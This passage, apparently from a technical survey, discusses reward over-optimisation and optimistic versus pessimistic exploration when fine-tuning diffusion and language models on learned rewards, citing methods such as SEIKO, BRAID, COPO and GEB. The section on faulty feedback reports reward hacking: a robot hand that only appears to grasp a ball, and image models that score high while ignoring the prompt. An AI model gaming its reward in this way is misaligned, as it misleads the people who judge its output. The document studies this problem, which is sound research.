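Greedy online learning also starts with B, but it then collects labels on B. After enough labels, B's fitted reward falls to about 0.40 and the learner switches to A, which gives 0.70. C's fitted reward is only 0.50, so the learner stays with A and never collects the labels on C that would correct this estimate.

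The optimistic learner also tries B first. Once the labels have lowered B's upper bound to just above 0.40, C has the highest upper bound, at 1.00 compared with 0.75 for A. The learner measures C, finds that it is worth 0.95 and keeps choosing it.

An online method collects new labels for the samples its tuned model favours, so it corrects overestimates even without a bonus. It needs the bonus to correct underestimates, as in the two-option bandit. Because over-optimisation comes from overestimates, most of an online method's protection against it comes from the new labels, which greedy learning also collects.

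Gao and colleagues estimate how much relabelling could help. If the learner covers the distance d in k equal stages and fits a fresh reward model at each, their formula for reinforcement learning becomes

d·(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 10, for example, a single reward model gives a gain of 0.8 and four successive ones give 6.3, because each new model returns the learner to the steep early part of the curve. This assumes that every new model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the original one. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and the greedy baseline's poor results in SEIKO's experiments suggest that it can fail.

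Relabelling also does not change a or the part of the error that resembles noise. Suppose each fitted reward equals the true reward plus an independent random error. Selecting samples with high fitted rewards then partly selects for positive errors, so their true rewards are on average lower than predicted, even if all the samples resemble the training data.

The three designs also show why a KL penalty alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the pre-trained model produces all three equally often, and we tune it on r̂ with a KL penalty of weight α. The closed-form solution multiplies each design's share by exp(r̂/α).

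| KL weight α | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Every choice of α puts the model somewhere on the same path, which leads to B. A heavier penalty stops the model earlier on that path but can't redirect it, because the penalty contains no information about which fitted rewards are wrong. In this example, it is best not to fine-tune the model at all.

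### Optimism without new labels

If the laboratory has spent its budget, the optimistic learner's first choice is final. It chooses B, as plain fitting does, and gets 0.40. The bonus does no additional harm here only because B already had the highest fitted reward.

If B's fitted reward were 0.65 instead, plain fitting would choose A and get 0.70. The optimistic learner would still choose B and get 0.40, because the bonus raises B's score to its upper bound of 1.15.

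This happens systematically, as a calculation from Gao and colleagues' paper makes clear. Let true rewards be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r̂ be the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. A sample with fitted reward r̂ then has an expected true reward of

r̂ / (1 + v)

Suppose two samples both have r̂ = 2. The expected true reward is 1.6 for the one from a well-measured region, where v is 0.25, but only 1.0 for the one from a poorly measured region, where v is 1. A bonus of one standard deviation of the error raises their optimistic rewards to 2.5 and 3, so the optimistic learner picks the sample from the poorly measured region. Among samples with equally high fitted rewards, it prefers those whose true reward is expected to fall furthest below the fitted reward.

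That preference is useful when choosing what to measure next, because the second sample is more likely to be exceptionally good, but it is a mistake when choosing what to manufacture or publish.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts the width instead of adding it, and optimises r̂ − w. In the example, the lower bounds are 0.65, 0.40 and 0.00, so it chooses A, which misses C but avoids B, and gets 0.70 without any new queries.

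Some of the researchers behind SEIKO applied this to diffusion models a few months later. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, introduce a method called BRAID for laboratories that have a fixed set of past measurements and cannot collect more. BRAID tunes the model to maximise

average of (r̂ − w) − α·KL(p‖p_pre)

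and the ideal result is

p(x) ∝ p_pre(x) · exp( (r̂(x) − w(x)) / α )

This is SEIKO's first round with a minus sign in front of w. The ensemble version correspondingly takes the lowest score from any head, where SEIKO takes the highest.

BRAID needs both the KL penalty and the width penalty because they prevent different failures. The pre-trained model may easily produce valid designs of a kind that nobody has measured, and the KL penalty does little to discourage them. The width penalty does discourage them, but it doesn't use the pre-trained model's information about which designs are valid.

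The two methods' guarantees also differ in a revealing way. As long as r̂ stays within w of r, BRAID's model falls short of any competing model by at most

2 · (average of w over the competitor's samples)

SEIKO's bound has the same form, but it averages w over the samples of its own tuned models. SEIKO can reduce that average by measuring those samples. BRAID cannot reduce its average, so its guarantee is strong only against competitors whose samples the old data already cover well. BRAID's shortfall is at most 0.10 against a model that always produces A, but the limit rises to 1.00 against one that always produces C, which is too loose to guarantee much.

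Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on datasets of about 700,000 DNA enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and about 300,000 short RNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes. They withheld the best sequences from the learner, keeping only those below the 95th percentile for DNA and the 60th for RNA. They used a network trained on separate data as the true reward. Both versions of BRAID produced sequences with higher true rewards than plain reward fitting did.

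The plain method was a fairly strong baseline because Uehara and colleagues let every method use true rewards to choose when to stop training. This also made the experiment not fully offline. They allowed 120 queries at each of 20 checkpoints, and the total of 2,400 is more than SEIKO's whole budget for proteins. BRAID's linear version also used its share of these queries to choose the strength of the width penalty.

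BRAID also beat plain fitting on images, but this is much weaker evidence for pessimism than the results on genetic sequences. For the linear version on images, Uehara and colleagues list a width multiplier of 0.001 and α = 1. By the closed form, the unscaled width would have to be about 700 to halve a sample's relative probability, so the penalty could hardly have changed the model unless the network's features are very large. For the sequences they list 0.1 and α = 0.001, so an unscaled width of only 0.01 reduces the relative probability by a factor of 2.7.

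### Combining an ensemble's scores

Researchers who tune language models have tried several ways to turn an ensemble of reward models into one cautious score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* traces three of them to work by Coste and colleagues in 2024: the mean, the minimum (called worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It derives all three from a single formula. If the possible rewards of a sample have some distribution, the pessimistic reward is

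−α · log( average of e^(−r/α) )

where α is again the weight of the KL penalty. This is the worst average reward that an adversary could bring about by changing the distribution, when the adversary also pays α times the KL divergence of the change. As α grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the minimum. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

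μ − σ²/(2α)

Changing both minus signs in the general formula to plus signs gives the optimistic formula, which equals μ + σ²/(2α) for a normal distribution. At very small α, the optimistic formula becomes the maximum over the ensemble, which is the rule SEIKO's bootstrap version uses.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1.

| Rule | α = 0.5 | α = 0.05 |
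|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean minus variance/(2α) | 0.63 | −0.40 |
| Exact pessimistic formula | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The variance rule is close to the exact formula at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.05 it gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model, which makes no sense. The normal approximation fails here because the scores fall into two separate groups.

The derivation shows when each rule is reasonable, but *A Unifying Lens* has no experiments of its own. It reports that Coste and colleagues found less over-optimisation with the cautious rules. It also reports that Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but warned that ensemble members can share the same faults. The minimum can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too similar. Weighting the variance by its theoretical 1/(2α) requires well-calibrated widths,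 which few reward models have.

### Penalties for suspicious samples only

A pessimistic method gives up some good designs along with the bad ones. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, is meant to limit this loss by applying the KL penalty only to the samples whose reward looks least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. The model is optimised for reward on the rest without this penalty.

To find them, GARDO ranks each batch by the reward that it is optimising and by two other reward models that it does not optimise. The uncertainty of a sample is

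(share of the batch it beats on the optimised reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

An image that beats 95% of the batch for legible text but only 40% and 30% on the other two scores, an average of 35%, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. An image that does equally well on all three has an uncertainty of zero and normally wouldn't be penalised. GARDO also replaces the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the tuned one, so that the penalty doesn't limit training permanently.

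He and colleagues report that penalising this small share of samples is enough to prevent over-optimisation and does not slow training. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' findings, because they tested an ordinary penalty that applies equally to every sample. GARDO's penalty depends on other reward models, so it includes information about where the optimised reward is likely to be wrong.

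Unlike the width w, GARDO's uncertainty is large only when the optimised reward is suspiciously high, so it would detect an overestimate like B but not an underestimate like C. It also does not shrink as labels accumulate, so it would be a poor guide to which samples to query.

Kim and Sim use a form of pessimism that needs no ensemble or labels. They replace an image's reward with the lowest reward of any image within a small distance ρ, approximated by taking one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. The idea is that a reward that collapses after a tiny change to the image probably reflects a quirk of the reward model. Over a tuning run, the size of this drop had a correlation of −0.80 with one independent preference score and −0.67 with another. These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, since the drop and the scores may both simply drift as training goes on. Stronger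 evidence is that optimising the lowered reward improved the other scores as well as the target.

### Explore with one bound and deploy with another

The choice between optimism and pessimism depends on what happens to the samples next. The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues recommends pessimism when the data are fixed and optimism when a laboratory can keep measuring. Most projects collect labels for a while and then have to deliver a result, so they face both situations. The natural procedure is to choose queries with r̂ + w, then tune a final model on r̂ or r̂ − w after the last batch of labels. The theoretical algorithm of Xiong and colleagues already separates these two roles.

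In the example, suppose the budget runs out after the laboratory has corrected B but before it has tried C. A final model tuned on r̂ + w would produce C, although the laboratory knows only that C's reward lies between 0 and 1. The reward is actually 0.95, but the laboratory would get it by luck. A final model tuned on r̂ − w would produce A, whose reward is at least 0.65. If the laboratory had also measured C, both rules would choose C.

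SEIKO has no such final step. Uehara and colleagues end every round, including the last, by tuning on r̂ + w, so the final model still favours samples whose reward is uncertain, even though nobody will measure them. PURE is similar, because it returns a policy chosen at random from those it used for exploring.

Training a cautious final model would need more computing but no extra queries, since the labels and fitted functions already exist. Uehara and colleagues don't report such a model, so we don't know how much true reward SEIKO loses by finishing on the optimistic reward. The bonus w in SEIKO's linear version is tiny, so the loss there is probably small, but subtracting w would also give almost no protection. A laboratory would first have to check that its widths are realistic.

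### When the feedback itself is wrong

Everything so far assumes that a query returns what people want, apart from noise. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from people's intentions, a source of over-optimisation that their experiments leave out. In one of their examples, a robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The judges approved of this behaviour, so more of their labels would only have reduced the uncertainty around a wrong reward.

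The image experiments with SEIKO, like those of Zhao and colleagues with PURE, have this problem because they used an aesthetic predictor in place of human viewers. In the BRAID paper, Uehara and colleagues note that this predictor gives high scores to nearly identical images whatever the prompt. So in that paper they had LLaVA, a vision-language model, check whether each image contained the animal named in the prompt, and images that failed scored zero.

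They applied this corrected score to four successive checkpoints of plain reward fitting, using 400 images from each. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Average corrected score | Images that failed the check | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.79 | 0 | 5.79 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.23 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 50 | 7.41 |
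| 4 | 0.20 | 389 | 7.27 |

The corrected score rises and then collapses, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The collapse comes entirely from images that don't match the prompt, since the few images at the last checkpoint that still show the right animal have high aesthetic scores. A perfect fit to the aesthetic predictor would not have prevented this, because the predictor's input doesn't include the prompt. SEIKO's published image scores include no check that images match their prompts, and when Kang and colleagues later reran SEIKO, its images matched their prompts poorly.

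Better exploration can make this worse. Suppose C's measured reward is 0.95 because of a fault in the measuring instrument, but people would rate it at 0.20. The greedy learner never tries C and ends with A. The optimistic learner finds C, confirms the 0.95 with repeated queries and settles on the worst of the three designs. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only the measured reward. A pessimistic learner avoids C only because nobody has measured it yet. It would also choose a design with a falsely high measured reward if the old data covered that design well.

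Reducing this kind of error requires information from another source. Liang and colleagues added a second reward, a model of human preferences, to the one for including the right objects. This restored the backgrounds and delayed the faults, but the faults could still dominate with enough training, so Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early. GARDO's two extra reward models and the LLaVA check work in a similar way, and each detects only some faults. The LLaVA check tested whether the image contained the animal, so a cat with five legs could still pass.

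## Does the idea carry over to human comparisons and language models?

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, so most human feedback on language models comes as comparisons. Optimism can work with comparisons too, but the uncertainty is then about how pairs of answers compare, and a learner that compares the wrong pairs can learn very little for a very long time. A language model also may not need a bonus at all, because the KL penalty already keeps its answers varied.

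### What a comparison can reveal

The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a reader prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 in reward raises the higher-reward output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 5 raises it to 99.3%. The learner fits r̂ by picking the function that makes the recorded choices most likely, instead of using least squares.

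The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine their overall level. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on that level, because a constant added to every r̂ cancels when the tuned probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

A bonus does need a fixed point, because the width for a single answer means nothing until the learner decides what to measure it against. The linear formula therefore uses the difference between two answers' features:

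z = φ(a) − φ(b)

w(a, b) = C·√(zᵀA⁻¹z), where A = Σ zⱼzⱼᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all pairs that readers have compared. The upper confidence bound on a's lead over b is r̂(a) − r̂(b) + w(a, b). One can use the average features of the reference model's answers in place of b. Writing a single answer involves no unknown transitions, so the learner needs to be optimistic only about the reward.

Some comparisons provide little information. If two answers are nearly identical, z is close to zero and A hardly changes. A comparison is also uninformative when one answer is much better than the other. Raising an answer's reward by 0.1 increases its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but by only 0.06 points when its reward is already 5 higher.

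### Counting how often an answer has appeared

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method called COPO. Its theory assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and constructs a confidence set around the most likely weights. Tuning the model on the most favourable weights in the set means maximising the usual objective (fitted reward minus KL penalty) plus a UCB term that is large when past comparisons cover the model's answers poorly.

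They prove that the total regret over T rounds grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also contains the factor 2 + e^B + e^(−B), which accounts for lopsided comparisons, where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. This factor rises from about 5 at B = 1 to 150 at B = 5.

To run the method on a real language model, Bai and colleagues make two substitutions. They replace the fitted reward and the KL penalty with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose formula for the reward of a single answer is

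r̂(x, a) = α·log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a constant for each prompt x

The constant cancels in every comparison. Suppose α = 0.1 and fine-tuning has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The first answer's implied reward is then higher by 0.1·log 4 = 0.14, which gives a 53% chance that a reader prefers it. DPO adjusts the model until these implied chances fit the recorded choices.

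The other substitution replaces the UCB term with a count. COPO maximises

−(DPO loss) + κ · (average of 1/√(N(x, a) + λ) over the model's own answers)

where N(x, a) is how often answer a to prompt x has appeared in the data and κ sets the strength of the bonus. This has the same form as the margin in the two-armed bandit.

Exact counts would be useless, because a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice. COPO instead estimates counts with a small network. Each time an answer appears, the training data pair it with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and the network learns by least squares to predict the list from the language model's features of the answer. The prediction that minimizes the squared error is the average of that answer's lists. After one appearance, every entry in the average is +1 or −1, so the mean square of the entries is 1. After four appearances it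 is about 1/4, and after N appearances about 1/N, so its square root estimates 1/√N. Because the network predicts from features, answers with similar features share a count.

Counting how often each answer was compared doesn't record which answers it was compared with. Suppose readers have compared A with B a hundred times and C with D a hundred times. With λ = 1, each of the four answers has a bonus of about 0.10, so all of them look well known. But nobody has learned whether A is better than C. The linear formula, with its parameter C set to 1, reflects this by giving a width of 0.10 for A against B and 1.00 for A against answer C.

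Bai and colleagues tested COPO on two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a new answer to each prompt in a third of the set. A ranking model with 0.4 billion weights compared it with two existing answers, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of simple instructions. SELM is an earlier optimistic method.

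| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, online DPO | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.5 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Zephyr, COPO | 26.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3, online DPO | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3, SELM | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3, COPO | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

COPO finishes ahead on both models. Bai and colleagues credit the better coverage of its data, but COPO already leads before its bonus can have changed the data. In the first round, COPO and DPO train on answers from the same starting model, and COPO beats DPO by 5.9 points for Zephyr and 2.8 for Llama. After the third round, when exploration has had two chances to improve the data, the leads are 4.7 and 2.4. The gain probably comes from some other effect of the bonus on training, or from how the methods were tuned, since Bai and colleagues took the settings for DPO and SELM from the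 SELM paper.

The bonus also had the side effect of favoring longer answers, which tend to be more novel. In Zephyr's last round, the answers grew longer and the corrected win rate fell slightly.

### Optimism inside the preference loss

Three other methods, VPO by Cen and colleagues, XPO by Xie and colleagues and SELM by Zhang and colleagues, need neither counts nor an ensemble. As in *Maximize to Explore*, the learner chooses a reward function that fits the data well and under which the best policy has a high value. That value has a closed form, and DPO expresses the reward through the policy, so the procedure reduces to the DPO loss plus one extra term. As implemented in XPO and SELM, this term slightly lowers the probability of answers that the reference model writes. VPO does this for answers from a fixed "calibration" distribution. The lost probability moves to other answers, so the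 model writes more unfamiliar ones. These methods have attracted attention because they take very little extra computing, but two theoretical papers from 2025 argue that the idea behind them is flawed.

### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine the value that the learner adds to its objective. For a reward r, the best achievable value after the KL penalty is

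α · log( average of exp(r/α) over the reference model's answers )

DPO sets r = α·log(π/π_ref), so exp(r/α) equals π/π_ref. The average of π/π_ref over the reference model's answers is the sum of π over all answers, which is always 1. For example, if the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.9·(0.6/0.9) + 0.1·(0.4/0.1) = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy and has no effect on training.

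This happens because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. A learner can add the same constant to every reward, which makes the best policy look more valuable without changing the comparisons or the policy.

With other penalties, the bonus does harm. For a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, the bonus becomes the average of √(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers. This average is 1 if the tuned model copies the reference model's 90/10 split and 0.89 if it moves to 50/50, so the bonus pulls the tuned model back towards the answers the reference model favours. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a family of penalties. For the standard KL penalty, they prove only that the bonus is useless.

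VPO's theory partly escapes this. It subtracts the average reward of the calibration answers, which fixes the level. The same substitution then leaves

−α · (average of log(π/π_ref) over the calibration answers)

which does depend on the policy. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that VPO, XPO and SELM as implemented avoid the cancellation, and they show that all three are special cases of their own repaired bonus. Their criticism therefore applies more to the formula that motivated these methods than to the code people run.

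The repair, called GEB, requires the bonus to raise an answer's probability more strongly the less often the reference model writes it. One version subtracts the average of π(a|x) over the reference model's answers, and two others use the average of 1/π(a|x) or a related function. In practice, Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on answers that lost their comparison, so that it doesn't lower the probability of the winners.

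GEB uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty, and the two can differ a lot. An answer that the reference model seldom writes may already have hundreds of labels from earlier rounds. GEB would still treat it as unexplored, even though those labels would have shrunk the width w.

The experiments ran three rounds on two models, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters to supply the comparisons. The win rates are percentages against the untuned model, with the KL penalty applied.

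| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus that cancels out | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The second row matches the first exactly, as the algebra requires. With the Hellinger penalty, the uncorrected bonus did 1.2 points worse than no bonus for Mistral and 2.9 points worse for Llama, which also supports the theory.

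The evidence for the repair is weaker. All three versions of GEB beat plain DPO, but only by 1.2 to 2.6 points, while some of the older bonuses did better than DPO and others did worse. On AlpacaEval, one version scored 2.6 points higher than DPO and another scored 0.8 lower. The tuned models did write more answers that the reference model finds unlikely, so the bonus changed their behaviour as intended. But the share of distinct two-word sequences, a rough measure of variety, barely changed, going from 27.0% to between 26.9% and 27.4%.

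### Comparing the wrong pairs

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find a different fault, which is in how these methods choose the two answers to compare. VPO draws both from its current policy. To see what can go wrong, suppose there are three possible answers, the best with a reward of 1 and the other two with a reward of 0. The reference model writes all three equally often, and the calibration distribution always gives the best one.

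With probability 4/9, the first comparison doesn't include the best answer. The learner then knows nothing about how the two poor answers compare with it. Being optimistic, it assumes that at least one of them leads by the largest possible margin, r_max, and it tunes the model to write them. The best answer's probability falls to at most

1 / (2 + exp(r_max/α))

The next comparison is therefore almost certainly between the two poor answers again. It shows which of them is better but doesn't test their supposed lead over the best answer, which was the reason for trying them. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best one for exp(r_max/α)/2 rounds. With r_max = 1 and α = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. They note that OpenAI's InstructGPT used a KL weight of 0.01 to 0.02, and at 0.02 the number of rounds is above 10²¹.

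This failure is worse than the greedy bandit learner's because optimism itself causes it. A greedy learner with no data on the best answer would give it a middling reward, so it would still generate that answer occasionally and soon learn how good it is.

The obvious fix is to take one answer from the current policy and the other from the calibration distribution. Li and Yan regard XPO and SELM as versions of this that calibrate against the reference model. This works badly if the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes an answer with a reward of 0, while two rare answers have rewards of 10 and 8. Both beat the usual answer more than 99.9% of the time, so the learner sees each win almost every time and can't tell which is better. The theorem for this case is much weaker than the example, guaranteeing a shortfall of only 0.01 with a probability of at least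 1/64.

Li and Yan's own algorithm takes one answer from the current policy and one from the previous round's, and recalibrates against the current policy each time. The opponent then improves along with the learner, so the matches stay close enough to be informative. Over T rounds, the regret grows as

T^((1+α)/(2+α))

This is close to √T when α is small and T^(2/3) when α = 1. The other factors in the bound grow only polynomially with r_max and the number of answers, with no exponential in r_max/α. Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids the exponential factor must have a slower rate in T.

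The result is hard to apply to language. The theory leaves out prompts and treats every answer as a separate option, so comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones. A bound that grows polynomially with the number of possible answers is useless for language, where that number is astronomical. Li and Yan report no experiments. Their advice on pairing could still be sound, and Xiong and colleagues already mixed answers from the latest and the previous model when they trained their mathematics models.

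### Does the KL penalty explore enough by itself?

The greedy learner in the two-armed bandit failed because it stopped drawing from option B. A model with a KL penalty can't do that, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1, tuning can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^(1/α) in either direction. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to prove that a learner can do well without a bonus.

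In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the tuned model and one from the reference model, and records which one the reader prefers. It then refits r̂ and tunes the model on r̂ without modifying it. The proof has three steps.

1. The shortfall in a round is at most 1/α times the average squared error of r̂, because the penalised objective is flat near its best point. The average is over a policy between the tuned model and the best one.
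2. That policy gives no answer more than e^(1/α) times its probability under the reference model. The error that matters is therefore at most e^(1/α) times the error on the reference model's answers.
3. Every comparison includes an answer from the reference model, so the squared error on such answers shrinks roughly as 1/t after t rounds. Adding 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

The total regret is therefore of order

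e^(1/α) · d · log(M·T/δ)

where d is the Eluder dimension of the reward class, M is the number of functions in it and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The KL-UCB algorithm of Zhao and colleagues also has logarithmic regret, but it has to compute an exploration bonus in every round.

The greedy learner's bound includes a factor of e^(1/α) that KL-UCB's bound doesn't have. This factor is only 2.7 at α = 1 and 7.4 at α = 0.5, but it is 22,000 at α = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ at α = 0.02. Greedy sampling is therefore provably efficient when the penalty is strong, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the weights InstructGPT used, assuming rewards on a similar scale.

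At least part of this factor reflects a real difficulty. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference model writes the rewarded answer once in a million times. At α = 0.05, the best tuned model would write it 99.8% of the time. A greedy learner that has never seen this answer has no reason to favour it and may need around a million draws to find it. An optimistic learner would try it once it had learned more about the more common answers. Li and colleagues also cite a result by Xie and colleagues that learners relying on the model's own randomness can need a number of samples exponential in 1/α.

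The proof also assumes that the class contains the true reward, that the learner finds the exact best fit, and that each prompt gets a single answer with no further turns. Regret includes the KL penalty, so the benchmark is the best penalised model, not the best answer. SEIKO's greedy baseline seems to have had almost no KL penalty, which puts it far outside the theorem's useful range, so its poor scores don't contradict the theorem.

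Wu and colleagues checked the theory in a small simulation with six possible answers and α = 1. Greedy and optimistic learners converged at a similar rate, and the optimistic ones had slightly lower regret. With so few answers and such a strong penalty, even a greedy learner keeps sampling every answer, so this is about the easiest possible test of greedy sampling.

### When only the top answer matters

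Many applications use a reward model just to pick the best of several answers. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) therefore measures regret only for the answer that r̂ ranks highest. By this measure, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. If the learner instead fits r̂ once to n comparisons of the reference model's answers, its expected regret falls exponentially with n.

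The result depends on Kang's assumption that, under every reward function in the class, the gap in reward between the best and second-best answers to each prompt is at least some fixed positive amount. If a fitted reward is close enough to the truth, the answer it scores highest is therefore the best one. Losses occur only when the fit is badly wrong, and the chance of that falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

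That total can still be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, the limit in Kang's theorem contains the factor e^(8B/α), where B is the largest size of a centred reward. With B = 1, this is about 3,000 at α = 1 and above 10³⁴ at α = 0.1. The gap condition is also doubtful for language, since the best answer usually has paraphrases almost as good. Kang argues that readers can't reliably tell such answers apart and that the condition should apply to answers that differ noticeably.

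Kang's simulation reuses the six-answer problem with a gap of at least 0.27. The learner's top choice was almost always right well before round 100, while the model it used to collect comparisons was still random. This supports the distinction between learning which answer is best and learning the whole tuned distribution. The simulation doesn't test whether a greedy learner can find a good answer that the reference model rarely writes, because its reference model wrote all six answers equally often.

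### Penalties other than KL

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a broad class of penalties. Each penalty is the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers, for some convex function f. Choosing f(u) = u·log u gives the usual KL penalty. An optimistic learner again has logarithmic regret. Like Li and Yan's algorithm, it compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

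The regret guarantee depends on the penalty through a constant that measures how sharply the tuned model changes when the reward changes. The constant is 1 for the usual KL penalty. For forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, it is the largest ratio π/π_ref that any candidate reward produces. This ratio could be very large if a good answer is rare under π_ref, so changing the penalty can make the guarantee much worse even though the regret is still logarithmic.

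Computing the bonus requires a search over reward functions in every round, so Wu and colleagues also give a rule that avoids this search. The rule chooses answers according to the derivative of f, which indicates how sensitive the best policy is to errors in the reward, and its shortfall shrinks as 1/T. Like the greedy result, this shows that the shape of the penalty can sometimes provide the exploration a learner needs without a confidence set.

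### Choosing pairs for a training set

In practice, researchers have mostly used uncertainty to decide which pairs of answers to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight language models each answer every prompt. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model predicts a reward r̂ and a width w for each answer. A selection rule picks two answers, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on the result before the next batch.

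The selection rules have different aims, as an example with three answers shows.

| Answer | Fitted reward r̂ | Width w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The InfoMax rule picks the pair whose outcome is least certain, which is A and B, because A's chance of winning could be from 45% to 90%. DeltaUCB, one of two new rules in the paper, picks the pair with the largest possible lead, which is A and C, where the lead could be as much as 3.4. A's chance of beating C is already known to be between 93% and 97%, so the label adds little information about the reward, but the pair gives the model a clear example of a good answer next to a bad one.

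Melikidze and colleagues report that their two new rules consistently beat the older heuristics and the standard bandit rules, including InfoMax. With the new rules, the pipeline matched or beat ordinary datasets using as little as one sixth of the labels.

The saving is large but hard to attribute to exploration. The rule that explores most did worse than the rules that favor pairs with a big difference in quality. None of the nine rules tested picks the pair with the largest gap in r̂ without also using w, so the contribution of the uncertainty estimate is unknown. The language model being trained also doesn't write the answers, so the method efficiently labels a fixed pool of answers, without the repeated sampling that SEIKO uses.

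### A tenfold saving on Gemma

The largest reported saving comes from a team at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion weights on up to 200,000 comparisons and tested four procedures:

- Offline learning collects all the comparisons on the original model's answers, fits one reward model and tunes against it.
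- Periodic learning collects new answers from the latest model after every 25,600 comparisons and retrains from the start.
- Online learning updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration is online learning with a different rule for choosing pairs.

The last procedure adds an epistemic neural network to the reward model, an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the shared language model. The ensemble increases the number of weights by less than 5%. Each member combines a fixed random network with a trained one, so that the members' predictions still differ where data are scarce. The current model generates 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that one answer beats the other, and the learner queries the pair for which these predictions vary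 most.

In one example, the task was to say whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so labeling that pair would not have been useful.

Unlike SEIKO, this method keeps exploration out of the final model. It uses uncertainty only to choose what to ask, and it trains the language model on the ordinary fitted reward, without the bonus that SEIKO adds. It also measures uncertainty for the pair itself, which avoids the fault in COPO's counts. However, it can only choose among the 16 answers that the current model happens to write, so it would still miss a very rare good one.

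Information-directed exploration matched offline learning on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. At $1.30 per human label, this would cut the cost from $260,000 to less than $26,000. Asghari and colleagues write that earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

They also predict a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed at a million comparisons. They fitted a two-parameter curve to the win rates and extended it until offline learning had used a billion labels, 5,000 times more than in any of their runs. The prediction is best read as a sign that the gap was still widening at 200,000 comparisons.

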